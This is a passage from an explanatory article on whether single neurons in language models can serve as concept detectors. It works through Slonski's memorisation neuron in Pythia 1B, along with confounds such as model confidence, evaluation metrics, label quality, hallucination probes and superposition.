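# Using a single neuron to detect a concept it was not trained to represent: spurious features, bias and how to check for them

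## What it means to use a neuron as a detector

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, which anyone with a copy of the model can record. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, have long looked for numbers that correlate with something a person can name, such as French text or a favourable review. The unit that produces one of these numbers is called a neuron. A researcher who finds a neuron whose value is high on French text and low on all other text can use it as a detector by running a new text through the model and labelling it French if the neuron's value is high.

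People have also tried to use single neurons to detect memorisation. Language models can recite parts of their training data word for word. This is bad for privacy and spoils tests of what a model can work out for itself, so a neuron that detected it would be useful. But no neuron was trained to do this. A neuron's activation may track memorisation, or it may track something that usually comes with memorised text, such as an old-fashioned style or near-certainty about the next word.

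### How a neuron gets its value

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("giraffe" might become "gira" and "ffe"). It keeps a vector for each token position, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Today's language models are transformers, stacks of layers that change the residual stream only by adding to it. In each layer, an attention module adds information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block adds the result of a computation that uses only the current position's vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

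Neurons in the usual sense sit inside the MLP block. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the standard formula for the activation of one neuron:

a = σ(w_in · x + b)

Here x is the residual stream vector after a rescaling step, w_in is the neuron's list of input weights, b is a constant and σ is a nonlinear function. The block then multiplies the activation by a list of output weights, w_out, and adds the result to the residual stream. The input weights determine which texts activate the neuron, while the output weights determine how its activation affects the rest of the computation.

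In a toy example, the residual stream is x = (2, −1, 0.5), and a neuron has input weights (1, 1, 2) and bias b = −0.5. The weighted sum plus the bias is 2 − 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. The neuron then applies GeLU, a common nonlinearity that barely changes large positive numbers and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. Here it turns 1.5 into 1.4. With output weights (0.5, 0, −1), the neuron adds (0.7, 0, −1.4) to the stream, and every later layer works from the changed vector. GPT2-medium, a small model by current standards, has 98,304 neurons that do this at every token.

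Some papers use "activation" for a neuron's value before the nonlinearity, and others for its value after. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) plots the activation of a neuron that separates memorised text on a scale from −6 to 2. The model uses GeLU, which never goes below about −0.17, so those values must come from before the nonlinearity. The difference matters because only the value after the nonlinearity reaches the rest of the model, and a wide gap between −6 and −2 before it becomes almost no gap after it. Many newer models use gated MLP blocks, which multiply two weighted sums of the input after passing one of them through a nonlinearity. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) takes that product as the neuron's activation, since the product scales the output weights.

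Some papers also use "neuron" for a single coordinate of the residual stream, which is different from a neuron in the MLP block. The MLP's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to treat the individual neuron as a natural unit. Nothing comparable happens in the residual stream, so in theory its coordinates should be no more likely to carry information than random directions. In practice some coordinates do stand out, and Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to a detail of the Adam optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

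### From a value to a verdict

A detector needs a target concept, which is the property it is supposed to detect. When that concept is memorisation, it should be distinguished from membership in the training data. Memorised text is training text that the model can reproduce word for word when given its beginning. A text is a member if it was in the training data at all, whether or not the model can reproduce it. A text can easily be a member without being memorised because, as Slonski notes from earlier experiments, a model needs more than a little repetition of a sequence to memorise it. So when a detector of memorised text finds nothing, the text may still have been in the training data.

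The simplest detector uses the neuron's activation on a token as a score, and labels the token "memorised" if the score is above a threshold and "not memorised" if it is below. (Slonski's neuron has low values on memorised text, so its sign has to be flipped first.) To label a whole passage, the researcher has to combine the token scores into one, usually by taking their mean or maximum, and this choice can change the label. Suppose a 200-token article contains a 20-token famous quotation, and the neuron scores 6 on each token of the quotation and 0 elsewhere. The maximum is 6 and the mean is 0.6, so with a threshold of 2.5, only the detector that uses the maximum flags the article.

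To illustrate how people grade such a detector, suppose it gives four memorised passages scores of 6, 5, 4 and 1, and four unmemorised passages scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1.

Cohen's d measures how far apart the two groups are relative to their spread. It is the difference between the group means divided by the pooled standard deviation. The means are 4 and 1 and the pooled standard deviation is 2, so d = (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Slonski counts a d of 1 or more as an effective separation.

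AUROC is the probability that a random memorised passage scores higher than a random unmemorised one. Here there are sixteen pairs of one memorised and one unmemorised passage. The memorised passage scores higher in every pair except two, where the one that scores 1 is paired with unmemorised passages that score 3 and 2. AUROC is therefore 14/16, or 0.875. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

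Precision and recall depend on a threshold, unlike these two numbers. Precision is the share of flagged passages that are memorised, and recall is the share of memorised passages that the detector flags.

| Threshold | Scores flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 6, 5, 4 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 2.5 | 6, 5, 4, 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/4 = 1.00 |

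Precision also depends on how common the target concept is. If the threshold stays at 2.5 but the four unmemorised passages are replaced by 400 with the same spread of scores, the detector flags 100 of them along with the same three memorised passages. Precision drops to 3/103, about 3%. Recall and AUROC stay the same, so a detector can have a high AUROC even when nearly all the passages it flags are false positives. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of detectors for faulty tool calls, favours AUROC for comparing models because it does not depend on how common the target is.

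### Why a neuron has no assigned meaning

Training adjusts all of a language model's weights, a little at a time, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in the training text. This procedure uses no labels such as "memorised" or "French". As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A neuron's weights end up at values that helped prediction in combination with all the other weights, and whether the neuron matches a human concept has to be discovered afterwards.

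Which neuron responds to a given concept depends a good deal on chance. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT2-medium models that shared an architecture and training data and differed only in their random seeds. By their measure, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one model, a little over 1%, had close counterparts in the others. A neuron's number therefore can't be used to find a matching neuron in another model. Even within one model, a neuron may respond to several concepts, because models appear to represent more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons, which is called superposition.

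Two other tools are linked to concepts in different ways. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a label. The label shapes the probe directly, but the probe may also use anything else in the training examples that predicts the label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active units. Each unit corresponds to a direction in activation space, called an SAE feature. No concept label shapes the feature, so a person or another model has to examine the texts that activate it and name it.

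The best-known detector that was found rather than designed is the "sentiment neuron". In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network only to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was an LSTM, an older design that carries a running state, here of 4,096 units, from one byte to the next. The sentiment neuron was one unit of that state, rather than a neuron in an MLP block. The researchers then fitted a linear classifier on the units to separate positive from negative reviews, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. The classifier used surprisingly few units, and its predictions depended mostly on the sentiment neuron.

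A single threshold on that unit classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. In *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the announcement accompanying the paper, the OpenAI team wrote that they were "very surprised" and tentatively suggested that knowing whether a reviewer is pleased helps a good deal in predicting the reviewer's next words. That is plausible, and it would also explain why a model trained on reviews developed such a unit. When Donnelly and Roegiest trained the same kind of model for *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), they also found a strong sentiment unit, but with the opposite sign.

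### Correlation, selectivity and use

When someone calls a unit a "sentiment neuron" or a "memorisation neuron", the name can stand for any of three claims:

- **Correlation:** the activation goes up and down with the concept.
- **Selectivity:** the activation responds to the concept and not to the things that accompany it.
- **Use:** the model relies on the activation to produce the behaviour.

Barez and colleagues describe a neuron that would satisfy all of them. Its activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and changing the activation by hand pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things. Researchers rarely have evidence this complete for a real neuron.

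Cohen's d, AUROC, precision and recall all measure how well a neuron's activation correlates with the labels on the texts the researcher collected. That is enough for some jobs, such as classifying new texts from the same mix as the test texts, because a detector that relies on a spurious feature will still work on them.

Selectivity matters once the mix of text changes. A confound is a property that correlates with the target concept in the data and could influence the score. If all the memorised passages in a test set are nineteenth-century speeches and all the unmemorised ones are recent blog posts, date is a confound, whether or not the neuron responds to it. A confound becomes a spurious feature if the detector responds to it, for example by giving high scores to new text written in an antique style.

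High accuracy cannot rule this out, as Klein (2026) shows in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be 1 when the target concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and let N be the same for a confound (Klein calls it a "nuisance"). Suppose one detector's score is T and another's is T + 0.5N. The second detector gives texts with the concept 1 or 1.5 and texts without it 0 or 0.5, so every positive still outranks every negative, and both detectors have an AUROC of 1. But adding only the confound to a text raises the second detector's score by 0.5 and leaves the first's unchanged.

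This also happens outside toy algebra. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) examines detectors meant to judge whether a scenario breaks a particular rule. One AUROC was 0.952, but a detector could score that high by recognising scenarios that sound like violations while ignoring the rule. On a benchmark that crosses rules with scenarios to remove such shortcuts, every low-compute detector performed at chance.

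When a neuron is mistaken for a detector of a concept, the cause is often the choice of negative examples, which rule out some correlated features but not others. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of looking for a neuron that represents politicians. If the negative examples are random words, a neuron that responds to people in general will pass the test, and if every example is a person's name, a neuron that responds to anything political will pass.

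There is strong evidence that the sentiment neuron correlates with sentiment, but much weaker evidence that it is selective for it. Radford and colleagues report that an earlier classifier, which used only words and short word sequences, reached 91.87% accuracy on the same IMDB reviews, less than half a point below the neuron. We would therefore expect similar accuracy from a unit that tallied happy and unhappy words. OpenAI's visualisation partly fits this explanation, since words like "best" and "horrendous" shift the unit's value sharply. But it also shows large shifts at the ends of sentences, on words with no sentiment of their own, which a simple tally would not produce.

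In a cruder test, Donnelly and Roegiest added the single word "Wonderful" to the end of short film reviews, and a classifier's accuracy fell from about 92% to 52%. The classifier used the final state of all 4,096 units, so the result doesn't show that the sentiment neuron in particular was at fault. It does show how much one added word could change the representation that includes the neuron. On IMDB reviews, which are roughly ten times longer, one added word made little difference, but ten lowered accuracy to 50%.

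Showing that a model uses a neuron requires changing the neuron's activation, because observing it can only show correlation. Radford and colleagues held the unit at +1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews, and the reviews were mostly favourable at +1 and mostly hostile at −1. The unit can therefore influence what the model writes, but this doesn't establish that the model depends on it. The usual test for dependence is ablation, which means setting chosen neurons to zero inside the network and measuring how much worse it does its original task. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to translation and language models.

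Donnelly and Roegiest also ran a different kind of experiment, which they called an ablation. They removed the sentiment neuron from the sentiment classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. On short film reviews, accuracy went from 91.76% to 91.87%, and classifiers built on 100 randomly chosen units usually beat the sentiment neuron alone. The network evidently held plenty of information about sentiment in other units, which weakens Radford and colleagues' suggestion that nearly all of it was in one neuron. But Donnelly and Roegiest didn't change the language model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model relied on the neuron to generate text.

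## A worked case: neurons that separate memorised from unmemorised text

Slonski looked for neurons that detect memorisation in Pythia 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Researchers often use Pythia models to study memorisation because they know exactly what was in the training data, a collection called the Pile. Slonski found a neuron that could be used to sort passages labelled memorised from those labelled unmemorised with about 99% accuracy. Whether that neuron detects memorisation depends on how Slonski chose the passages and what the labels mean.

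### From 100 passages to one neuron

Slonski first tried passages from sources that a model is likely to have memorised, such as famous speeches, Bible verses, nursery rhymes, software licences and common disclaimers, and kept the 100 whose words the model predicted correctly and with very high confidence. For each one, Slonski found a similar passage that the model had not memorised, for example another speech of the same style and length. Random text would have been a poor comparison, because a neuron that responds only to the kind of text could have separated it from the memorised passages.

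Slonski then labelled individual tokens by hand. If the model had memorised only part of a passage, Slonski labelled only that part as memorised. For words made up of several tokens, Slonski used only the last token, because a model that has just read "gira" can predict "ffe" without remembering the passage. Each passage contributed at most 100 tokens. The final set had 10,000 tokens, half of them memorised. The memorised tokens came from only 100 passages, about 50 from each, and tokens from the same passage have a lot in common.

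Next, Slonski ran all of this text through the model, recorded activations throughout the network and ranked them by Cohen's d. Other statistics, including AUROC, gave similar results. Many activations had a d of 1 or more, and the largest share of these was in the MLP blocks. In Slonski's example, a threshold of −1.3 on neuron 6181 in layer 10 classifies the opening of the Gettysburg Address as memorised and a speech about what people regret at the end of their lives as unmemorised. The best neuron in layer 10 classified about 99% of the tokens correctly.

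The neuron's position in the network calls for some caution. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traces where Pythia 1B changes as it learns to reproduce text. The changes are spread across the whole model but are concentrated in the MLP blocks, which fits Slonski's results, and in the lower layers, which fits less well. The neuron is in layer 10, in the upper half of the model's sixteen layers (numbered from 0). It could be responding to a consequence of memorisation, such as the text being easy to predict, that can also have other causes.

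Slonski lists three reservations about using a single neuron as a detector:

- The size of the activation doesn't necessarily correspond to how thoroughly the model has memorised a token.
- A feature that was "not explicitly designed to detect memorization" may introduce artefacts or unintended biases.
- The model may contain better representations of memorisation that no single neuron, or small group of neurons, captures.

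### What the 99.9% measures

Slonski responded to these reservations by training probes, which can combine many activations. Probes need far more labelled text than one person can produce by hand, so Slonski used a neuron to label the text. After testing the best candidates with manual and automated methods, Slonski chose neuron 1857 in layer 10.

The new text was a random selection of 200,000 documents, or about 400 million tokens, from SlimPajama, a large public collection of training text. Slonski left out the part that contains computer code. He labelled tokens "memorised" wherever the neuron's activation stayed in the memorised range for at least ten tokens in a row. He used the same rule with the threshold inverted to find unmemorised tokens, and collected a million of each. Probes trained on these labels were 99.9% accurate on tokens held back from training.

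But the labels on the held-back tokens also came from neuron 1857, so the 99.9% measures how often the probes agree with the neuron. It could be just as high if the neuron responded to something other than memorisation. Suppose the neuron labels 1,000 passages as memorised and 1,000 as unmemorised, but 100 of those it labels as memorised are actually website boilerplate. A probe that copies the neuron exactly scores 100%, while a better probe that labels the boilerplate as unmemorised scores 95%, because each of its 100 corrections counts as a mistake.

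A probe can also easily agree with a neuron. Before the nonlinearity, a neuron's activation is a weighted sum plus a constant, which is also what a linear probe computes. A probe that reads the vector entering the layer 10 MLP block could get close to 100% by learning the neuron's input weights. The ten-token rule makes this even easier because it excludes stretches of text where the activation kept crossing the threshold. Slonski's probes were already very accurate at layer 3, so they can't all have learned the neuron's weights from layer 10, but they still only had to predict what the neuron would do.

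The probes address the third reservation because they can use more than one neuron, but the second remains. If neuron 1857 has a bias, the probes learned that bias from a million examples.

Slonski points out a different problem with the 99.9% accuracy. The memorised tokens came from particular kinds of text, such as books, speeches and licences, while the unmemorised tokens could come from anything, so a probe might have learned to recognise the kind of text rather than memorisation. Slonski checked this by testing a probe on a curated set in which the memorised and unmemorised passages were of the same kinds, and its accuracy stayed near 100%.

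This is a much better test. A probe that only recognised speeches would fail it, because both groups contain speeches. Since the set is curated, its labels also presumably come from a person rather than from neuron 1857. However, Slonski doesn't say whether the passages were new or were the same pairs used to find the neuron. If they were the same pairs, the test is partly circular, because those pairs helped determine which neuron labelled the probe's training data. Even if the passages were new, there would still be a problem with what "memorised" means here.

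### Labels defined by confidence

A passage counted as memorised if the model predicted it with very high confidence, so the two groups differ in confidence by construction. Suppose the model's top guess has an average probability of 0.97 in the memorised passages and 0.45 in the unmemorised ones. A neuron that only tracked this probability would separate the groups very well, even if it had nothing to do with memorisation. Matching the passages for style and length doesn't help, because the passages were labelled by confidence.

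The matched passages also can't show how often this kind of mistake happens. Measuring that would require passages that the model has never seen but still predicts confidently, and Slonski's procedure would wrongly classify those as memorised.

Slonski found that some activations that separated the groups well represented something broader, such as certainty, which one coordinate of the residual stream tracks quite closely. Slonski therefore added samples in which the model is confident for other reasons and labelled them as unmemorised. In these samples, the model could copy from earlier in the text, retrieve a known fact or continue an obvious pattern. A neuron that tracked only confidence would wrongly flag them as memorised, and Slonski took this into account when choosing neuron 1857.

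This is a sensible safeguard, and it makes the simplest version of the confidence explanation less likely. But Slonski doesn't report how many of these samples there were or how neuron 1857 did on them. The three kinds also leave out formulaic prose, a very common source of confident predictions. "Please read these terms carefully before using this website" is easy to predict because thousands of sites have something like it, yet it doesn't repeat earlier text, state a fact or follow a pattern the way a number sequence does. A neuron that responded to stock phrasing could pass every test described so far.

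Individual tokens are a problem too, because a model may be able to predict some tokens in a memorised passage without having memorised them. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, took partly trained Pythia models and continued training two versions of each. Both versions were trained on nearly the same data, but one was also trained repeatedly on some new passages until it had memorised them. They then checked which of the memorised tokens the other version could also predict. In the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, that version predicted about 25% of 2,000 tokens correctly without ever having been trained on the passages. Some of the passages were randomly shuffled tokens, which are nearly impossible to guess, so the share is probably higher in ordinary prose.

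In Huang and colleagues' example from the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, the model's prediction of "thank" depended on its representation of the opening words, but its prediction of "you" right afterwards did not. Slonski's rules remove cases like "gira" and "ffe", but not cases like "thank" and "you".

If the model could have predicted a quarter of Slonski's 5,000 memorised tokens without having memorised the passage, the best neuron in layer 10 must still have classified nearly all of those 1,250 or so tokens as memorised, because its 99% accuracy means it made only about 100 errors on the whole set. In that case, the neuron can't be signalling that the model is using memory to predict the current token. It would have to respond to something that persists through the passage, such as its familiarity, or to something the easy tokens share with the others, such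 as the model's confidence.

### Text a model can complete without having seen it

High confidence would still be a good label if only memorised text could produce it. Several experiments have tested whether a model can complete a passage word for word without having been trained on it.

Huang and colleagues studied sequences that a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model could reproduce even though they were rare in the training data. These made up 6% of the memorised sequences in their sample. The researchers sorted the rare sequences by hand. They found that 54% were templates whose variable parts usually appeared in the prompt, 21% were slight variants of other texts, 17% were number sequences or repetitions, and 8% combined frequent patterns. Some only looked rare, because a search for exact matches misses variants. Others were not memorised, because a version of the model saved before the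 sequence appeared in training could already produce it.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, ran a more direct test. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model and found 151,598 sequences of 50 tokens whose second half it could reproduce exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. Across the model sizes tested, the new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,000 deleted sequences, and that model completed 74.4% of them. Many of the sequences were licences and other boilerplate, which were also among Slonski's sources of memorised text.

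These results are less dramatic than they sound. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a few random sequences that the models could still complete after deletion, and found near-duplicates of every one. When they used a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the models completed only about 1% of the targets. Those were more often simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

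*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that near-duplicates should count as training data because the model has seen their content. By that standard, the sequences that Liu and colleagues looked up remained in the training data. This seems right, and it limits how much the experiments tell us about Slonski's labels. Pythia 1B surely saw the Gettysburg Address many times, since it appears in so many places online, and no one would expect a model to guess it. The labels are much less secure for disclaimers, manuals and licences, where a model can often reconstruct a passage from hundreds of similar ones.

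### Better labels

The cleanest way to test whether a model has memorised a passage would be to train it again without the passage and compare how well the two models predict it. The difference is called counterfactual memorisation. But measuring it requires retraining for every passage or group of passages, which takes far too much compute for large models.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a cheaper substitute. Let p be the beginning of a passage and s its continuation. By Bayes' rule,

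P(s | p) = P(s) · P(p | s) / P(p)

The continuation can therefore have a high probability for two reasons. It may be likely after almost any beginning, so P(s) is large, or it may be tied to this particular beginning, so P(p | s) / P(p) is large. Their example of the first is a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". To tell the two apart, they estimate P(s) by averaging the continuation's probability over many beginnings drawn at random from the training data. They count a passage as memorised only if P(s | p) is both high and many times larger than P(s).

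Between 55% and 90% of the sequences that count as memorised under the usual test failed this one, though the exact share depends on the thresholds chosen. In a small experiment with 50 passages, the measure correlated well but imperfectly with counterfactual memorisation (0.71). A slogan that a model has memorised from thousands of copies might be likely after many different beginnings, and would then fail this test.

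Cooper and colleagues compare training text with similar text that the model can't have seen. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model the beginnings of passages from Wikipedia entries. The model reproduced the next ten tokens about 7.5% of the time for entries in the training data and about 1.8% of the time for entries written later. About a quarter of the apparent cases of memorisation at this length were therefore false positives. Slonski also used a minimum length of ten tokens for memorised stretches in SlimPajama, but identified them by the neuron's activation rather than the model's output.

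Slonski's matched passages resemble these later Wikipedia entries but serve a different purpose. Cooper and colleagues choose entries the model hasn't seen, then measure how predictable they are. Slonski chose passages the model had not memorised, using high confidence as the sign of memorisation. Only Cooper and colleagues' method can show how often a model is confident about text it has never seen.

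Labels based on confidence can also be wrong in the other direction. For the books that Cooper and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 70B, a 50-token continuation needed a probability of only 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ to count as evidence of memorisation, because comparable unseen text was even less probable. That is an average of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 per token, far below "very high confidence". The model would almost never reproduce such a passage, so it isn't memorised in the strict sense, but training on it still affected the model. The same could be true of some of Slonski's unmemorised passages.

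Better labels for the Pythia models already exist. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses a public list of every sequence in the Pile for which a Pythia model, given 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. Everything on the list is training text, but the list alone doesn't separate memory from prediction because, as the researchers note, a model can reproduce a repetitive or counting sequence that it has never seen. They therefore divide the list into three categories. A sequence is "recitation" if the training data contains at least six duplicates of it, even if it is a simple counting sequence. Among the rest, repetitive and counting sequences are "reconstruction" and everything else is "recollection".

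One of their findings could be used to test a neuron like Slonski's. In general, a model predicts memorised text much better than unmemorised text. But among sequences with many copies in the training data, the 12-billion-parameter model predicted memorised and unmemorised ones about equally well. A researcher could build a test set from those sequences alone. A neuron that tracks confidence should do badly on it, while one that tracks exact reproduction should still do well. The test would be demanding, since many of the unmemorised sequences probably differ from the model's output by only a token or two.

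"Memorised" may not describe a single thing inside the model. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier trained image-recognition networks to classify sequences by the pattern of attention between their tokens. The networks could not easily distinguish the categories of Prashanth and colleagues. They did much better with a simpler division between sequences whose ending the language model can mostly infer from their beginning ("guess") and all other memorised sequences ("recall"). Attention in the lower layers mattered most for identifying guesses, and attention in the last layers for identifying recall. If one neuron in layer 10 flags both kinds, it must respond to something they have in common, and the obvious candidate is that the model predicts both easily. Slonski's pattern-matching samples should have excluded some such neurons, but they covered only the clearest guesses.

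### Errors and priming

Slonski also looked for mistakes. Some passages in SlimPajama had high memorisation scores even though the model predicted them badly, with an average loss above 2. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so an average of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.14. Slonski read 1,000 of these passages and sorted them:

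| Kind of passage | Share |
|---|---|
| Mostly well predicted, with a few large losses | 79.2% |
| Calls to action, such as "Click here to..." | 10.6% |
| Disclaimers | 7.4% |
| Other | 2.8% |

Slonski regards the first group as correct. They are mostly website templates in which only a name or a few details change from page to page. In a 20-token passage, for instance, fifteen template tokens might each have a loss of 0.05, and the five tokens of a company's name and address might each have a loss of 9. The average is 2.3, even though the model knows the template well. Whether this counts as memorisation depends on the definition. The model has memorised the template but not the passage, which it can't reproduce word for word.

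Slonski counts the next two groups, 18% of the total, as errors. They are short, conventional phrases that the model had not memorised "in the traditional sense". We would expect this kind of mistake from a neuron that responds to stock phrasing. The problem may have begun when Slonski chose the neuron, since the sources of memorised text included common disclaimers. If so, the examples of memorised text used to choose it included the same kind of text that Slonski later counted as errors. The neurons had also classified all of these passages as memorised, so the probes' errors came from the neurons.

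The detector flagged these passages even though the model predicted them badly. This can be consistent with the confidence explanation, because a model can be confident and still have a high loss. If a template usually continues with one company's name and this page has another, the model may be very confident in the wrong name, which produces a very large loss.

We also can't estimate the detector's error rate from the 1,000 passages, because Slonski selected them for their high loss and not at random from everything the detector flagged. The more worrying errors would be passages that the model predicts well but has not memorised, and these have a low loss. To look for memorised text that the detector had missed, Slonski examined low-loss passages that the probes had not classified as memorised or repeated, and found that some other known mechanism explained each of them. Slonski reports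 no similar check of the low-loss passages that the detector flagged, which is where most of the false positives would be if it were detecting confidence instead of memorisation.

In the more revealing priming test, Slonski put different text in front of speeches that the model had not memorised and measured the probe's output on the first 20 usable tokens of each speech. The scale runs from 0 for unmemorised to 100 for memorised.

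| Text placed before the speech | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.9 | 14.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| "Here is a text" | 63.8 | 30.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Here is a passage from the Bible" | 85.9 | 58.4 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| Five unmemorised speeches | 44.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Five memorised speeches | 87.5 | 76.4 | 52.0 | 25.1 |

Putting five memorised speeches in front of the speech raised the value at layer 9 from 0.2 to 52, although the speech itself had not changed. Five unmemorised speeches had almost no effect, so the length of the added text was not the cause. The false mention of the Bible had a large effect in the early layers, but this had mostly disappeared by layer 9. The effect of the memorised speeches usually wore off as the text went on, and the value fell to 0 after the first 20 tokens. Even so, if an essay opened with several famous quotations,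 this probe could give false positives in the author's own words.

Slonski found that the model's predictions hardly changed in any of these cases, so the probe's output rose without much change in confidence. The confidence explanation doesn't predict this. The probe seems to respond in part to whether the surrounding text is well known. Slonski ran this test on the probes rather than on neuron 1857, so we don't know whether the neuron behaves the same way, although the probes learned from its labels.

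A related test, on memorised speeches, also suggests that the probe doesn't detect only confidence. When Slonski placed five exact copies of a memorised speech before the speech itself, the memorisation probe's value at layer 9 fell from 99.8 to 37.6, while a similar probe for repetition rose from 0 to 100. The model should have been most confident here, since it could copy the earlier text. Slonski's safeguard of labelling repeated text as unmemorised when choosing the neuron may explain the drop. But the model had still memorised the speech, so a detector with its threshold at 50 would have missed it.

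## What else the neuron's activation carries

### Certainty as a shared cause

Slonski found that coordinate 1668 of Pythia 1B's residual stream tracks the model's certainty. The lower its value, the more probability the model tends to give its top guess, with a correlation of about −0.7 at layer 13. Memorised tokens have low values, and by Cohen's d the coordinate was consistently among the best at separating them from unmemorised tokens at every layer. But repeated tokens also have low values, and completing a word or recalling a fact can have the same effect. Slonski therefore had reason to worry that a coordinate with a high Cohen's d might be detecting confidence rather than memorisation.

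Memorisation probably lowers this coordinate indirectly, by making the model's next-word predictions more confident. The coordinate falls just as far when the predictions are equally confident for another reason.

An invented example shows how well such a neuron can do before anyone notices. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 when the model gives its top guess a probability above 0.9, and 0 otherwise. It is 1 on 95 of 100 memorised tokens, on 5 of 100 ordinary unmemorised tokens, and on 90 of 100 unmemorised tokens that the model can copy from earlier in the prompt. A researcher uses it to detect memorisation and flags every token where it is 1. (For AUROC, a tie counts as half a win.)

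| Unmemorised tokens in the test | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary | 5 | 95/100 = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 100 ordinary and 100 repeated | 95 | 95/190 = 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 100 repeated | 90 | 95/185 = 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

Every row uses the same neuron, which looks like a very good detector when the comparison is ordinary text but is close to chance when the comparison is repeated text. Slonski's safeguard of labelling repeated text as unmemorised would have ruled this neuron out, but such a safeguard only covers the causes of certainty that the researcher thinks to include.

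Detectors of hallucination, meaning plausible but false output, have a similar weakness, and the evidence for it is stronger. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Cheang, Chan and colleagues gave two models 12,293 factual prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and divided the wrong answers into two kinds. A model that strongly links Obama with Chicago may answer "Chicago", which is wrong here but would be right for a prompt about where he studied. The researchers call this an associated hallucination. A model that has learned nothing about the person may still name a city, but the answer has little to do with the name, and they call this an unassociated hallucination.

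To sort the answers, they blocked attention from the person's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted a wrong answer as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. Then they tested how well several signals could separate each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
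|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's vector | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's vector | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probes work well when the model has nothing to recall and poorly when it recalls the wrong thing. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. The page-view results in the last row support this. Page views contain no information about the model's internal states, yet they detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do, because models know more about popular subjects. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 5% were correct. Among the most popular, 52% were correct,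 but the share of associated errors also rose, from 1% to 14%.

Some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers comes from the sorting rule, which required these errors to depend heavily on the subject's name. But corrupting the vectors at the subject's position and at the last position also affected both groups in much the same way, which the rule didn't guarantee. An AUROC of 0.69 is clearly above chance, so the last token's vector may hold a little information about truth. A detector's overall score could easily hide poor detection of associated errors, because 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated, and those are much easier to detect.

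These detectors were probes, which can use many activations. A detector that uses only one coordinate of the last token's vector is unlikely to do better than a probe that can use all of them.

### Superposition

Superposition can give a neuron several unrelated meanings, unlike a certainty neuron, which has a single meaning even if it isn't the one the researcher wanted.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, gave each its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. When features share dimensions,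 an active feature makes others that point in a similar direction look slightly active too. This interference is less of a problem when features are rare, since two of them seldom occur together.

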